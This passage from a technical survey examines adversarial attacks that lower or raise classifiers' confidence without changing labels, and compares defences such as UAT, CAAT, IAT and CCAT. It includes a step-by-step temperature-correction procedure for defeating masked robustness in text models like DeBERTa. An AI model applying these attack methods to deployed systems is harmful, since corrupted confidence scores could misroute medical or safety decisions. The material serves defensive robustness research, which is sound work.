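| Rise in entropy (nats) | 0.76 | 0.14 | Adversarially trained |
| Rise in cross-entropy | 0.35 | 0.32 | Almost equal |
| Decision at a threshold of 0.6 | Accept, then accept | Accept, then defer | Undefended |
| Decision at a threshold of 0.8 | Accept, then defer | Defer, then defer | Depends on the baseline |

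The attack lowers the adversarially trained model's confidence less, yet afterward only the undefended model's confidence is still above a threshold of 0.6. At a threshold of 0.8, the attack changes only the undefended model's decision, because the adversarially trained model would have sent this X-ray to the radiologist anyway. A researcher who counts changed decisions would call the adversarially trained model robust, but the hospital would have a model that sends a healthy patient's X-ray to the radiologist whether or not there is an attack.

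The adversarially trained model's advantage is a factor of about five when measured by entropy and 1.7 when measured by confidence, because the same fall in confidence adds less entropy to a model that starts out unsure. Ledda and colleagues measured entropy, which favours models that start with low confidence.

### An undefended model is a low bar

Galil and El-Yaniv found that ordinary models' uncertainty estimates are so easy to damage that doing better than an undefended model proves little. Suppose an attack makes an undefended model defer 60 percent of a hospital's healthy patients to radiologists, and makes an adversarially trained model defer 20 percent. Training has removed two thirds of the damage, but the hospital still can't use the model if its radiologists can handle only 5 percent.

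Studies can also appear to disagree because they use different baselines. *Using Adversarial Training to Improve Uncertainty Quantification* reports that adversarial training consistently made uncertainty better at flagging wrong predictions, on both clean and attacked inputs. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* reports worse error rankings, but it compares adversarial training methods only with each other, so the two findings are compatible.

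### Confidence has a ceiling and a floor

In the X-ray example, an overconfidence attack could raise the undefended model's confidence by at most 0.01, from 0.99 to 1, but it could raise the adversarially trained model's confidence by up to 0.38. Measured by the change in confidence, the undefended model would therefore look almost perfectly robust. A study that tests only overconfidence attacks and reports only this change could reach the opposite conclusion from a study of underconfidence attacks on the same two models.

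The maximum miscalibration attack has a related problem. It lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones, so its mix of directions depends on the model's accuracy. The undefended ResNet that Obadinma and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100 has 88 percent accuracy, so the attack is an overconfidence attack on 12 percent of the images. Their three leaderboard models have accuracies between 62 and 69 percent, so for them it is an overconfidence attack on 31 to 38 percent. Part of any difference in ECE between these models comes from that mix. Reporting right and wrong answers separately would remove the problem.

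### A stable confidence can be useless

A model that gives every input the same probabilities has an uncertainty span of zero, so it would rank best by span despite being useless. A narrow span is good only if the model's confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones.

A developer can get almost the same result from a useful model without changing its predictions. With temperature scaling, where $T$ is the number that divides the logits, a two-class model's confidence depends only on $T$ and the gap $g$ between the two logits:

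$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}.$$

Suppose an attack shrinks the gap from 3 to 1. The table compares the ordinary model with a copy that uses a temperature of 100.

| | $T = 1$ | $T = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, clean | 0.953 | 0.5075 |
| Confidence, attacked | 0.731 | 0.5025 |
| Change in entropy (nats) | 0.39 | 0.0001 |
| Threshold equivalent to a gap of 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.5055 |
| Decision | Accept, then defer | Accept, then defer |

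The attack barely changes the copy's entropy, but it does the same harm once the developer adjusts the threshold to the new scale. With two classes, temperature never affects which of two images has the higher confidence, so the copy is no more informative than the original and no harder to attack. With more classes, temperature can change how some images rank by confidence, but it still adds no information to the logits.

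Adversarially trained models aren't nearly this extreme, but their low confidence may partly explain their narrow spans. Across the 14 reliable CIFAR-10 models in Ledda and colleagues' tables, underconfidence on clean images has a rank correlation of about 0.84 with a narrow span, compared with 0.44 for robust accuracy. For the eight ImageNet models, the correlation between underconfidence and a narrow span is about 0.58. This doesn't prove that the narrow spans are an artefact, because effective adversarial training could cause both. But ranking models by raw span also largely ranks them by how unsure they were on clean images.

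Recalibration can remove most of adversarial training's apparent advantage. Applying a temperature of 0.5 makes an underconfident model more confident, and is equivalent to squaring each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. In the X-ray example, this would raise the adversarially trained model's confidence from 0.62 to 0.84 on the clean image and from 0.45 to 0.57 under attack. The attack would then reduce its confidence by 0.27 instead of 0.17, close to the undefended model's drop of 0.29.

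Rescaling can mislead in the other direction when the measure is ECE. If Obadinma and colleagues' Compression Scaling raises confidences without changing their order, a hospital that sends the least confident fifth of a given set of attacked images to a radiologist would still send the same images, however much the ECE had improved.

AURC combines the quality of the ranking with the number of errors. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, the AURC of a network with standard AT on CIFAR-10 rises from 3.4 percent on clean images to 23.4 percent under PGD. Its error rate also rises from 14.9 to 45.3 percent. Even if every wrong answer had lower confidence than every right one, the AURC for an error rate $e$ would be

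$$\text{AURC}_{\min} = e + (1-e)\ln(1-e),$$

which is 1.2 percent for the clean images and 12.3 percent under attack. More than half of the 20-point rise would therefore have occurred with a perfect ranking. AUROC compares the confidence of a randomly chosen right answer with that of a wrong one, so the number of errors doesn't affect it directly. It fell from 0.868 to 0.777, a much milder result.

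### Extreme confidence can hide a weakness

A failed attack may mean that no harmful change exists within the budget, or that the attacker's search missed one. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* how easily a model's confidence can make the search fail. They studied text classifiers under misclassification attacks that swap words or alter characters. These attacks try many small edits and keep those that lower the probability of the correct class. If the model gives one class a probability near 1 on almost every input, or splits the probability almost evenly between classes, the edits hardly change the output and the attacker can't tell which ones help.

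Raina and colleagues made DeBERTa, a language model, extremely confident or extremely unsure on a two-class set of film reviews by changing only the temperature, which cannot change a label. They also trained versions with PGD-based adversarial training and with DDi-AT, a variant of adversarial training. DDi-AT normalises the gradients during training, and they found that this step made models extremely overconfident. The table shows results against PWWS, a word-swapping attack.

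| Version | Mean confidence, clean | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Attacked, after temperature adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.971 | 89.0% | 20.4% | – |
| Ordinary, very high temperature | 0.500 | 89.0% | 25.2% | 20.9% |
| Ordinary, very low temperature | 1.000 | 89.0% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| PGD training | 0.976 | 88.2% | 26.7% | – |
| PGD training, normalised gradients | 1.000 | 88.6% | 64.5% | 25.2% |
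| DDi-AT | 1.000 | 87.9% | 61.1% | 22.2% |

The overconfident versions looked up to about three times as robust as the ordinary model. The last column gives the accuracy after the attacker corrected for the temperature (the lower figure where Raina and colleagues tried two ways of choosing it). The attacker's procedure is simple:

1. Collect the model's logits on a labelled validation set.
2. Choose the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on that set, or the one at which a trial attack does the most damage.
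3. Run the attack on a copy of the model with its logits divided by that temperature.
4. Give the altered texts to the original model and count the correct labels.

PGD training with normalised gradients appeared to add 44 points of robust accuracy, but only about five remained when the attacker adjusted the model's temperature. For the overconfident models, fitting the temperature by cross-entropy was enough to make the attack work. This failed for the underconfident model, so the attacker had to search for the temperature that lowered accuracy the most. Raina and colleagues also attacked the DDi-AT model with altered texts found using the ordinary model. This lowered its accuracy, but by less than adjusting the temperature did.

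These experiments don't include confidence attacks, but a confidence attack searches through the same outputs. The effect may be smaller for image models. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient, so a small gradient works as well as a large one unless the computer rounds it to zero. The underconfident text model, whose confidence was stuck at one half, also gained much less than the overconfident ones. Ledda and colleagues' image models are underconfident, but even the Addepalli model's mean confidence of about 0.47 is well above the ten-class minimum of 0.10. Extreme confidence is therefore unlikely to explain the image models' narrow spans by itself.

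An earlier study does suggest a problem for image models. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn et al., 2021) examined 19 networks trained to be robust and found that both overconfidence and underconfidence led to inaccurate estimates of their robustness.

### When a weaker attacker does more damage

Li and colleagues found that some TRADES runs mask gradients, which can mislead an attacker even when the model's confidence isn't extreme. The clearest sign was that an attacker with less information did better. In one unstable CIFAR-100 run, the model labeled 28.7 percent of images correctly under PGD but only 12.2 percent under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. In a normal run with the same settings, accuracy was almost the same under both attacks. Li and colleagues flag a run as unstable when the gap reaches eight points.

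Whether this happens depends on details that many comparisons leave out. With a weight of 3 on the divergence term and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten runs were unstable at a batch size of 128, seven at 256 and none at 512. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 also removed the problem at a batch size of 128. Some unstable runs recovered later in training, so the result can depend on which saved version of the model a researcher tests. Researchers often save the version with the highest accuracy under PGD, which may favour a version from a point in training when PGD was failing.

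Li and colleagues tested only misclassification attacks. But a PGD confidence attack uses gradients from the same network, so it would probably also underestimate an unstable model's vulnerability. Ledda and colleagues report that their attack losses converged, although this can also happen when unreliable gradients stall the search. A black-box attack with the same confidence objective would be a useful check.

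More recent work shows that results can depend heavily on whether the attacker can optimise against the model being tested. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* measures damage as the fall in AUROC, using token probabilities as the model's confidence. Images optimised against one model, Gemma-3-12B, lowered its AUROC by 0.44 to 0.51 on three sets of questions. The same images lowered the AUROC of three other models by only 0.006 to 0.024 on average. A test that used only these images would have made the other models look almost immune, but the AUROC of one of them, LLaVA-OV-7B, fell by 0.71 to 0.76 when the attacker optimised against it directly.

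An attacker may also know about the defence and design an attack to defeat it, called an adaptive attack. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* tests a score based on whether a prediction stays the same under small changes to the image. Against a PGD misclassification attack that was not designed to defeat the score, with a budget of 4/255, the score separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.80. Confidence alone scored 0.105, because the attack made the model very confident in the wrong labels. The paper does not claim adversarial robustness, because it does not test stronger adaptive attacks. Any defence of confidence tested only against a standard attack may likewise fail against an adaptive one.

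### Designing a fair comparison

A fair test of adversarial training would change the training method and hold everything else constant. It could work like this:

1. Train pairs of models with the same architecture, data and augmentation, one with adversarial training and one without. Repeat each pair with several random seeds, since Li and colleagues found large differences between seeds.
2. Fit a temperature for each model on clean images held back from training, and attack the recalibrated models.
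3. Choose a threshold for each model that defers the same share of clean images, say 20 percent, and keep it fixed during the attack.
4. Run underconfidence and overconfidence attacks separately at several budgets. Use more than one objective, with and without gradients, and adapt the attacks to the defence. For each image, keep the most harmful result that leaves the label unchanged.
5. Report how many right answers the first attack pushes below the threshold, and how many wrong answers the second lifts above it.

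Setting each model's threshold by deferral rate can reverse the result of the X-ray example. The undefended model may be so confident on most images that it needs a threshold of 0.95 to defer 20 percent of them, while the adversarially trained model may need only 0.40. The attacked X-ray has a confidence of 0.70 with the undefended model and 0.45 with the adversarially trained one, so the undefended model would defer it and the adversarially trained model would not. A shared threshold of 0.6 gives the opposite result. The shared threshold is still the right test for a hospital that cannot change its threshold, but the result depends on each model's confidence before the attack as well as on the attack's effect.

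This design also exposes a model that gives every image the same confidence. No threshold can defer just 20 percent of its images, so the hospital would have to pick them at random, and the error rate among the accepted images would be about the same as if it had deferred none.

Recalibration is still necessary even when the deferral rates match. It gives the attacker's search usable probabilities, and with more than two classes it can change which images the model ranks lowest in confidence. The temperature should be fitted on clean images only, because a developer won't know in advance which attack to expect.

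Models with matching deferral rates can still differ in accuracy. Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Obadinma and colleagues' ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 88 to 79 percent, so the share of images open to an overconfidence attack because the model misclassified them rose from 12 to 21 percent. The adversarially trained model could therefore accept a smaller fraction of its wrong answers but more of them in total. A fair report would give the error rate among accepted images before and after each attack, as well as the number of decisions that changed.

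## Which training objectives protect against lowered confidence?

Developers can train a model directly against attacks that lower its confidence. The three main proposed methods are Underconfidence Adversarial Training (UAT), Calibration Attack Adversarial Training (CAAT) and Inverse Adversarial Training (IAT). Each keeps the two-step structure of adversarial training but changes the inner step to search for an altered image that lowers the model's confidence without changing its predicted label. The outer step then trains the model to give the true label a high probability on that image.

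### A search that stops at the decision boundary

Let $C$ be the score the attacker wants to lower, such as the confidence or the lead of the top class over the runner-up. The general form is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ -\log p_y(x+\delta_u) \right], \qquad \delta_u = \underset{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon}{\arg\min} \; C(x+\delta) \;\text{ with the predicted label unchanged.}$$

The hospital's classifier labels the healthy patient's X-ray "normal" at 0.94. AT's search might end at an image with 0.05 for "normal" and 0.90 for "infection", while an underconfidence search has to stop at something like 0.50 for "normal" and 0.49 for "infection". Training on AT's image, which has a cross-entropy of 3.00, pushes the "normal" logit up with a gradient of magnitude 0.95. The underconfidence image is a milder training example because its cross-entropy is 0.69 and its gradient has magnitude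 0.50.

AT searches the same altered images as the new objectives, so they can add little when AT achieves a low worst-case loss. They can help only where AT fails to do so. One conjecture is that AT's hardest examples lie so far across the decision boundary that training on them does little to improve the model on examples closer to it.

### Underconfidence Adversarial Training

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues built UAT by using their own attacks in adversarial training. The inner search looks for images on which two classes are equally probable or, with ConfSmooth, the probability is spread over all classes. In the usual framework, the outer loss would be the cross-entropy between the model's predictions on those images and the true labels.

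The choice of attack affects the strength of the training signal. An exact tie between two classes produces a gradient of magnitude 0.50 on the true class's logit, and an even split over ten classes produces one of 0.90. ConfSmooth can therefore generate examples with a much stronger training signal if its search gets close to an even split over all classes. *The Confidence Trap* lists the failure to reach such even splits as a weakness of existing underconfidence objectives for graph networks.

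Martínez-Martínez and colleagues report that UAT was the most robust defence against every underconfidence attack they tried on CIFAR-10, and that it matched or beat AT against misclassification attacks while using half the gradient steps. If AT uses ten search steps per image, each batch needs 11 forward and backward passes, including the one that updates the parameters. With five search steps, UAT would need six passes, about 45 percent fewer.

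These claims from the paper's abstract are promising, but first place in a ranking doesn't show how far an attacker can still lower UAT's confidence. The ranking covers one of the study's seven datasets, and the attacks presumably include those UAT was trained on, which would favour it. The abstract also doesn't report accuracy or calibration on clean inputs, and a hospital would need both before replacing an existing model.

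### Calibration Attack Adversarial Training

Obadinma and colleagues designed CAAT to cover confidence in both directions. It trains only on altered images, which it generates with the white-box attacks from the same study. With the maximum miscalibration pattern, one training step works like this:

1. Run the model on a clean batch and record the predicted label $k$ for each image.
2. If $k$ is correct, run PGD to shrink the lead of class $k$ over the runner-up. If $k$ is wrong, run PGD to raise the probability of class $k$.
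3. Keep only changes that leave $k$ as the predicted label.
4. Compute the loss on the altered images with the true labels, and update the parameters to lower it.

The cost is close to that of AT with the same number of steps, because both methods run a PGD search on every image.

AT perturbs images to lower the probability of the true class. CAAT does the same when it lowers confidence in a right answer and, with two classes, when it raises confidence in a wrong one. Their searches therefore differ only on correctly classified images that AT would push across the decision boundary. This suggests that CAAT should behave like a weaker version of AT.

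On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 88.1 percent without a defence, 84.2 percent with CAAT and 79.0 percent with AT. The table shows how much each method lowers the ECE under the black-box maximum miscalibration attack, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.05, and how CAAT affects clean calibration.

| Network and dataset | Attacked ECE, CAAT | Reduction from CAAT | Reduction from AT | Clean ECE, undefended | Clean ECE, CAAT |
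|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.504 | 17% | 29% | 0.052 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 0.264 | 34% | 80% | 0.035 | 0.017 |
| ResNet-50, GTSRB | 0.324 | 23% | 62% | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 0.537 | 13% | 16% | 0.064 | 0.026 |
| Vision transformer, Caltech-101 | 0.316 | 24% | 45% | 0.137 | 0.048 |

CAAT does worse than AT in every row, even though it was built for this type of attack. The gap is largest for the ResNet on Caltech-101. But CAAT reduces performance less when there is no attacker. With the vision transformer on CIFAR-100, CAAT has a clean accuracy of 92.2 percent, compared with 88.6 percent for AT, and a clean ECE of 0.026, compared with 0.066. Its attacked ECE is only 0.018 higher than AT's.

 

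A weak inner search may also explain CAAT's poor results. The white-box underconfidence attack applies only part of each update to keep the predicted label unchanged, which gives the model easier examples to train on. Obadinma and colleagues don't test this explanation.

### A correction after training

Compression Scaling, from the same study, needs no retraining. It divides the confidence range into equal bins and maps each bin to a narrower, higher one. For each image, it then finds the temperature that moves the confidence to the matching position in the new bin. If it maps confidences from 0.5 to 1 onto the range from 0.9 to 1, the attacked X-ray's confidence rises from 0.57 to 0.914, and the hospital files the image as it would have without the attack. The confidence of a mislabelled image at 0.57 rises by the same amount, so the hospital files that image too.

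Compression Scaling had the lowest ECE under attack in five of the six combinations of network and dataset. It corrects the scale of the confidence scores, so this result isn't evidence that the model is more robust.

### Inverse Adversarial Training

The preprint *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* builds its defence on an attack with a two-term loss. The Inverse Adversarial Attack (IAA) searches for the alteration that minimises

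$$-\log p_y(x+\delta) \; - \; \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x+\delta).$$

The first term rewards a high probability for the true class $y$. The sum rewards an even split over all $K$ classes, and is the loss that Ledda and colleagues used alone for their underconfidence attack. The weight λ sets the balance, and a short derivation gives the prediction the search aims for:

1. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $(1+\lambda)p_k - (t_k + \lambda/K)$, where $t_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others.
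2. Setting the slope to zero gives the true class a probability of $\dfrac{1+\lambda/K}{1+\lambda}$ and every other class $\dfrac{\lambda/K}{1+\lambda}$.
3. The true class therefore leads by $\dfrac{1}{1+\lambda}$, which is always positive.

With ten classes and λ = 5, the target probability is 0.25 for the true class and 0.083 for each of the others. The true class's target is 0.55 at λ = 1 and 0.18 at λ = 10, where its lead over each other class is only 0.09. A small lead leaves little room for error, and in the preprint's tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy under the attack fell as λ rose from 1 to 10. The remaining experiments use λ = 5.

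IAT takes these images as its training data:

1. Start from random noise within the budget.
2. Take $T$ signed gradient steps of size $\varepsilon/T$ to lower the two-term loss.
3. Compute the cross-entropy on the altered image with the true label, and update the parameters to lower it.

The search takes about as much compute as a PGD search of the same length. Its steps are so small that a pixel can reach the maximum allowed change only if every step moves it in the same direction. A combined version, AT+IAT, also trains on ordinary adversarial examples, so it needs two searches per image.

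Unlike a confidence attack, IAA pulls the image towards the true label, whether or not the model originally predicted it. In one example, a network labels a photograph of a mosque "water tower" with a confidence of 0.672. After the attack, it labels the photograph correctly with a confidence of 0.047, a correction no real attacker would want to make.

This also affects the preprint's main measure, the difference between accuracy and mean confidence. If a model starts with 80 percent accuracy and the attack corrects half its mistakes, measured underconfidence grows by ten points even if mean confidence stays the same.

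When the attacker had access to the model and a budget of 0.03, the attack left an undefended ResNet-18's mean confidence 0.69 below its accuracy, and a VGG19's 0.24 below. But images made for one network did not make either of the other two tested networks underconfident. Obadinma and colleagues had more success with transfer on CIFAR-100, where images made with PGD for a vision transformer lowered a ResNet-50's mean confidence from 0.92 to 0.73.

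The name IAA can mislead readers who know *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment*, which uses "inverse adversarial attack" for a search that produces high-confidence examples, the opposite of what IAA does.

### How well IAT resisted its own attack

The preprint compares IAT and AT+IAT with ordinary training, AT and two methods designed to limit confidence on altered images. All the models are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. The attack budgets range from 0.02 to 0.1, and the largest is about three times the usual 8/255.

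IAT resisted IAA best overall, though AT+IAT did slightly better at budgets below 0.08. Standard AT gave some protection, which the preprint attributes to AT raising the lowest confidence near each image. The two methods that limit confidence left models more vulnerable than ordinary training did, so a defence against attacks that raise confidence can make a model more vulnerable to attacks that lower it.

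Under a PGD misclassification attack, AT kept more labels correct than IAT, but IAT still gave partial protection without training on any such examples. AT+IAT kept about as many labels correct as AT. Based on these results, the combined objective is the better choice for a developer who has enough compute to run both searches.

The evidence is thin, however. The preprint is unfinished, and the tables meant to compare IAA with Obadinma and colleagues' underconfidence attack contain no numbers. The evidence that IAT protects against lowered confidence therefore comes only from the attack it was trained on. The curves for the trained models also start at a budget of 0.02, so they don't show how IAT affects clean accuracy or clean calibration.

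### Searching for changes in evidence or in prediction sets

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* proposes Evidential Adversarial Training (EV-AT), which penalises any large change in the model's output instead of targeting low confidence. The network produces non-negative evidence $e_k$ for each class $k$. The probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$ divided by the sum of these values over all classes. The inner search looks for the input alteration that most changes the logarithms of the $\alpha_k$. The outer loss fits the model to the labels on clean inputs and penalises that change, much as TRADES penalises a change in probabilities.

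If each $\log \alpha_k$ can move by at most ρ, each probability can change by at most a factor of $e^{2\rho}$. With ρ = 0.1, this means a confidence of 0.95 can't fall below about 0.78. This limit is loose for high confidences. The true minimum is 0.94, which occurs when $\log \alpha_k$ falls by 0.1 for the top class and rises by 0.1 for all the others.

According to its developers, EV-AT improved the trade-off between robust accuracy and the ranking of errors on CIFAR-10 without extra training compute. They tested it on clean images, misclassification attacks and natural corruptions such as noise. EV-AT plausibly also resists underconfidence attacks, since its penalty covers them, but those tests don't measure this.

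Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, apply a related idea to models that return a set of labels. Conformal prediction builds sets that contain the true label with a stated frequency, and a less certain model needs larger sets. Suppose a simple rule adds labels until their probabilities total at least 0.90. The set for the clean X-ray contains only "normal", at 0.94, while the set for the attacked one contains "normal" and "infection", at 0.57 and 0.35. Bao and colleagues' attack enlarges these sets by maximising the model's uncertainty, and they use it to extend adversarial training. A system that defers whenever the set has more than one label would make the same needless referrals as the hospital with a confidence threshold.

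### Why this training can also protect labels

A mathematical argument partly explains UAT's reported success against misclassification attacks. Suppose a model labels an image correctly, and the true class leads the runner-up by at least 0.10 on every permitted alteration that keeps the label. Then no permitted alteration can change the label, because the straight line from the clean image to a mislabelled one would pass through correctly labelled images with a lead below 0.10.

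Complete protection against the class-pair attack implies protection against misclassification under the same budget. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model can keep every label while the predicted class's lead falls to 0.01. Both statements concern a single image and an exact search, so they don't guarantee that a trained model will behave this way on new images.

Other parts of the explanation are conjecture. The boundary is closer to the clean image than the worst misclassified point is, so the search may need fewer steps to reach it, which could explain why UAT needs less computation. Milder examples may also conflict less with fitting the clean images, which could explain CAAT's higher clean accuracy.

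*Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization* offers indirect support. It studies robust overfitting, in which a model's robustness on training images fails to carry over to new ones, and finds that models whose robustness carries over better are less certain about the adversarial examples in their training data. It proposes lowering this certainty before generating the examples. This method still trains on misclassification attacks, so it doesn't show that examples on the correct side of the boundary have the same benefit.

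Training with a shorter search may also leave a model vulnerable to longer attacks. The one-step training that Arce and colleagues tested did not protect against a 50-step attack. UAT's half-length search is far less extreme, but models trained with it still need to be tested against long searches and attacks that don't use gradients.

### Could wrong answers become more confident?

A model can resist lowered confidence by moving the decision boundary further from its images or by producing larger logits. Producing larger logits is easier, but it raises confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones. With two classes, doubling the logits raises an attacked image's confidence from 0.73 to 0.88, and it does the same for a wrong answer that started at 0.73.

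Ledda and colleagues' two-class model makes the danger more precise. Return to the 100 equally blurred X-rays, of which 90 are "normal" and 10 show an infection. The classifier labels all of them "normal" with probability α, and the attacker can move β = 0.05 of probability. If training lowers the confidence on every image, whether the label is right or wrong, the average loss is

$$-0.9 \log(\alpha - \beta) - 0.1 \log(1 - \alpha + \beta),$$

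which is lowest when $\alpha - \beta = 0.9$. The classifier learns to give the right confidence under attack, and is overconfident on clean images.

| Training | 90 correctly labelled images | 10 mislabelled images | Learned confidence on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No change | No change | 0.90 |
| AT | Confidence lowered | Confidence raised | 0.86 |
| Maximum miscalibration (CAAT) | Confidence lowered | Confidence raised | 0.86 |
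| Confidence lowered on all images | Confidence lowered | Confidence lowered | 0.95 |
| Confidence lowered on correct images only | Confidence lowered | No change | 0.905 |

IAT falls in the fourth row, because pulling a mislabelled X-ray towards "infection" lowers the confidence in "normal". The ten infected patients would then receive a "normal" result at 0.95 confidence, above both the hospital's threshold and the 0.90 that ordinary training would give. UAT's row depends on whether it also attacks images that the model gets wrong. AT+IAT combines opposing forces, which is a reason to expect better clean calibration than from IAT alone. These are predictions from a simplified model with a fixed attack strength, not measurements.

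None of the reported experiments settles the question. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues' abstract covers underconfidence and misclassification attacks, but not confidence in wrong answers. Obadinma and colleagues' attack on CAAT raises confidence in wrong answers, but it also lowers confidence in right ones, and the ECE combines the two. CAAT's low ECE on clean inputs is mildly reassuring, although an average over mostly correct predictions can hide a few confident mistakes.

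The IAT preprint tests what it calls an overconfidence attack, but this is the ordinary PGD attack that changes the label. Under that attack, models trained with IAT were less overconfident than models given ordinary training. The result doesn't show how confident IAT models are in their mistakes on clean images, or how far an attacker could raise that confidence without changing the label. Researchers could answer the question about clean images by reporting Grabinski and colleagues' measure, the mean confidence on wrong predictions, for each model before and after this kind of training.

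## Which training objectives protect against raised confidence?

Raised confidence is harmful when the model's answer is wrong or the input belongs to none of its classes. Training against it must lower confidence in those cases but keep it high on correct answers. Standard adversarial training can't do this, because its target is full confidence in the true class however much the attacker has altered the image. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (CCAT; Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) instead trains the model to give altered images low confidence, so that a system can reject them on that basis.

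### A target that fades with distance

AT searches for the altered image on which the true class has its lowest probability. CCAT searches instead for the one on which some wrong class has its highest:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} \; \max_{k \neq y} \; p_k(x+\delta).$$

AT's and CCAT's searches can select different images. Suppose an attacker can alter an infected patient's X-ray so that the model's probabilities for "infection", "normal" and "mass" are either (0.05, 0.48, 0.47) or (0.09, 0.90, 0.01). AT's search selects the first because its cross-entropy is higher (3.00 against 2.41), while CCAT's search selects the second. A hospital that automatically files images with at least 0.90 confidence would send the first to a radiologist but file the second as "normal".

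The target for the altered image is a mixture of the true label and an even split over the $K$ classes:

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda \cdot \text{onehot}(y) + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}.$$

Here onehot($y$) gives the true class a probability of 1, and ρ controls how quickly the target approaches a uniform distribution as the perturbation grows. Stutz and colleagues used ρ = 10, which makes this change fast. The table shows the targets at this setting for a three-class X-ray model with a perturbation budget of 0.03.

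| Size of the change, as a share of ε | λ | Target for the true class | Target for each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 13% (one step of an 8-bit image) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

One training step works like this:

1. Split a batch of labelled images into two halves.
2. Run the search on each image in the first half, and measure the size of the change it found.
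3. Compute λ from that size, and mix the target.
4. Add the cross-entropy between the altered images' predictions and their mixed targets to the ordinary cross-entropy on the clean half, and update the parameters to lower the sum.

Stutz and colleagues expected the low confidence to carry over to changes that are larger than ε or measured by other norms. The adversarial training objective does not have this effect, and they argue that high confidence is hard to extend sensibly to regions that training did not cover.

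The fading target can also preserve clean accuracy. Stutz and colleagues analyse a toy problem with two inputs exactly ε apart and different labels. AT trains the model towards both labels at both points, so the best classifier under its loss gets the rarer input wrong. CCAT's target at distance ε is an even split between the labels, so the model can still label both clean inputs correctly.

### The original results

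Stutz and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it rejects at most 1 percent of correctly labelled clean images. They then took the test images that an attacker can get past the threshold and measured the share that can pass with a wrong label. For each image they kept the worst result from seven attacks. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The "noise" column gives the share of random-noise images that an attacker could alter until the model accepted them. All figures are percentages.

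| Dataset and training | Clean error, no rejection | $L_\infty$, 0.03 (used in training) | $L_\infty$, 0.06 | $L_2$, 2 | Noise accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, AT | 3.4 | 56.0 | 88.4 | 99.4 | 86.3 |
| SVHN, CCAT | 2.9 | 39.1 | 53.1 | 29.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, AT | 16.6 | 62.7 | 93.7 | 98.4 | 75.0 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 15.2 | 43.5 | 81.0 | 70.9 | 76.2 |
| CIFAR-10, CCAT | 10.1 | 68.4 | 92.4 | 52.2 | 0.0 |

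The AT models in the table were trained on half-clean batches, as CCAT was. The TRADES model is a much larger network trained by others, so its lead under the $L_\infty$ attacks may be partly due to its size.

On CIFAR-10, CCAT did slightly worse than AT against the attack it trained on and much better against the $L_2$ attack. The test in the noise column is the closest to a pure overconfidence attack on unfamiliar inputs, and CCAT's result there is striking. Most of the other successful attacks change a correct label and then raise confidence in the wrong one above the threshold, so they test confident misclassification more than confidence by itself.

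On SVHN, the best single run of any attack reached an error of 23.6 percent against CCAT, while all 84 runs together reached 39.1 percent. Against AT, the figures were 52.1 and 56.0 percent. Stutz and colleagues concluded that CCAT is harder to attack. But since combining the runs raised CCAT's error so much, a better attack may raise it further.

### Stronger attacks on CCAT

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) introduced a stronger attack in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*. It runs separately for each wrong class, maximizes that class's probability, and keeps the most confident result. They counted an image as safe if the model labels the clean version correctly and no perturbation within the budget makes the model accept the image with a wrong label. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CCAT kept 43.7 percent of images safe under the original PGD attack and 27.7 percent under the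 new one. At 16/255, a budget CCAT had not trained on, the new attack reduced the share from 38.2 to 8.8 percent.

AT with a plain confidence threshold kept 50 percent of images safe at 8/255 and 10.5 percent at 16/255. CCAT was meant to improve on AT but did worse at both budgets. Its advantage at larger budgets also disappeared on SVHN but remained on MNIST, where CCAT kept 75.5 percent of images safe at a budget of 0.4 and AT kept none. Chen and colleagues tested only $L_\infty$ attacks, so the $L_2$ and noise results still depend on the weaker search.

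*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) offers a possible reason for the failures. CCAT's training fits a target for the true class's probability, but the system uses the highest probability, whichever class has it, to decide whether to reject an image. These are the same probability when the prediction is right, but when the model misclassifies an image, the highest probability belongs to another class and may not follow the pattern that training set for the true class.

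### Why low confidence nearby makes needless deferral easier

CCAT's target depends on how far the image has been perturbed, not on whether the label has changed. Suppose an attacker perturbs a healthy patient's X-ray as much as the budget allows. One model still assigns "normal" a probability of 0.94 and each of the other two classes 0.03. A second model assigns all three classes equal probability.

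| Prediction on the altered X-ray | AT's loss | CCAT's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.06 | 2.36 |
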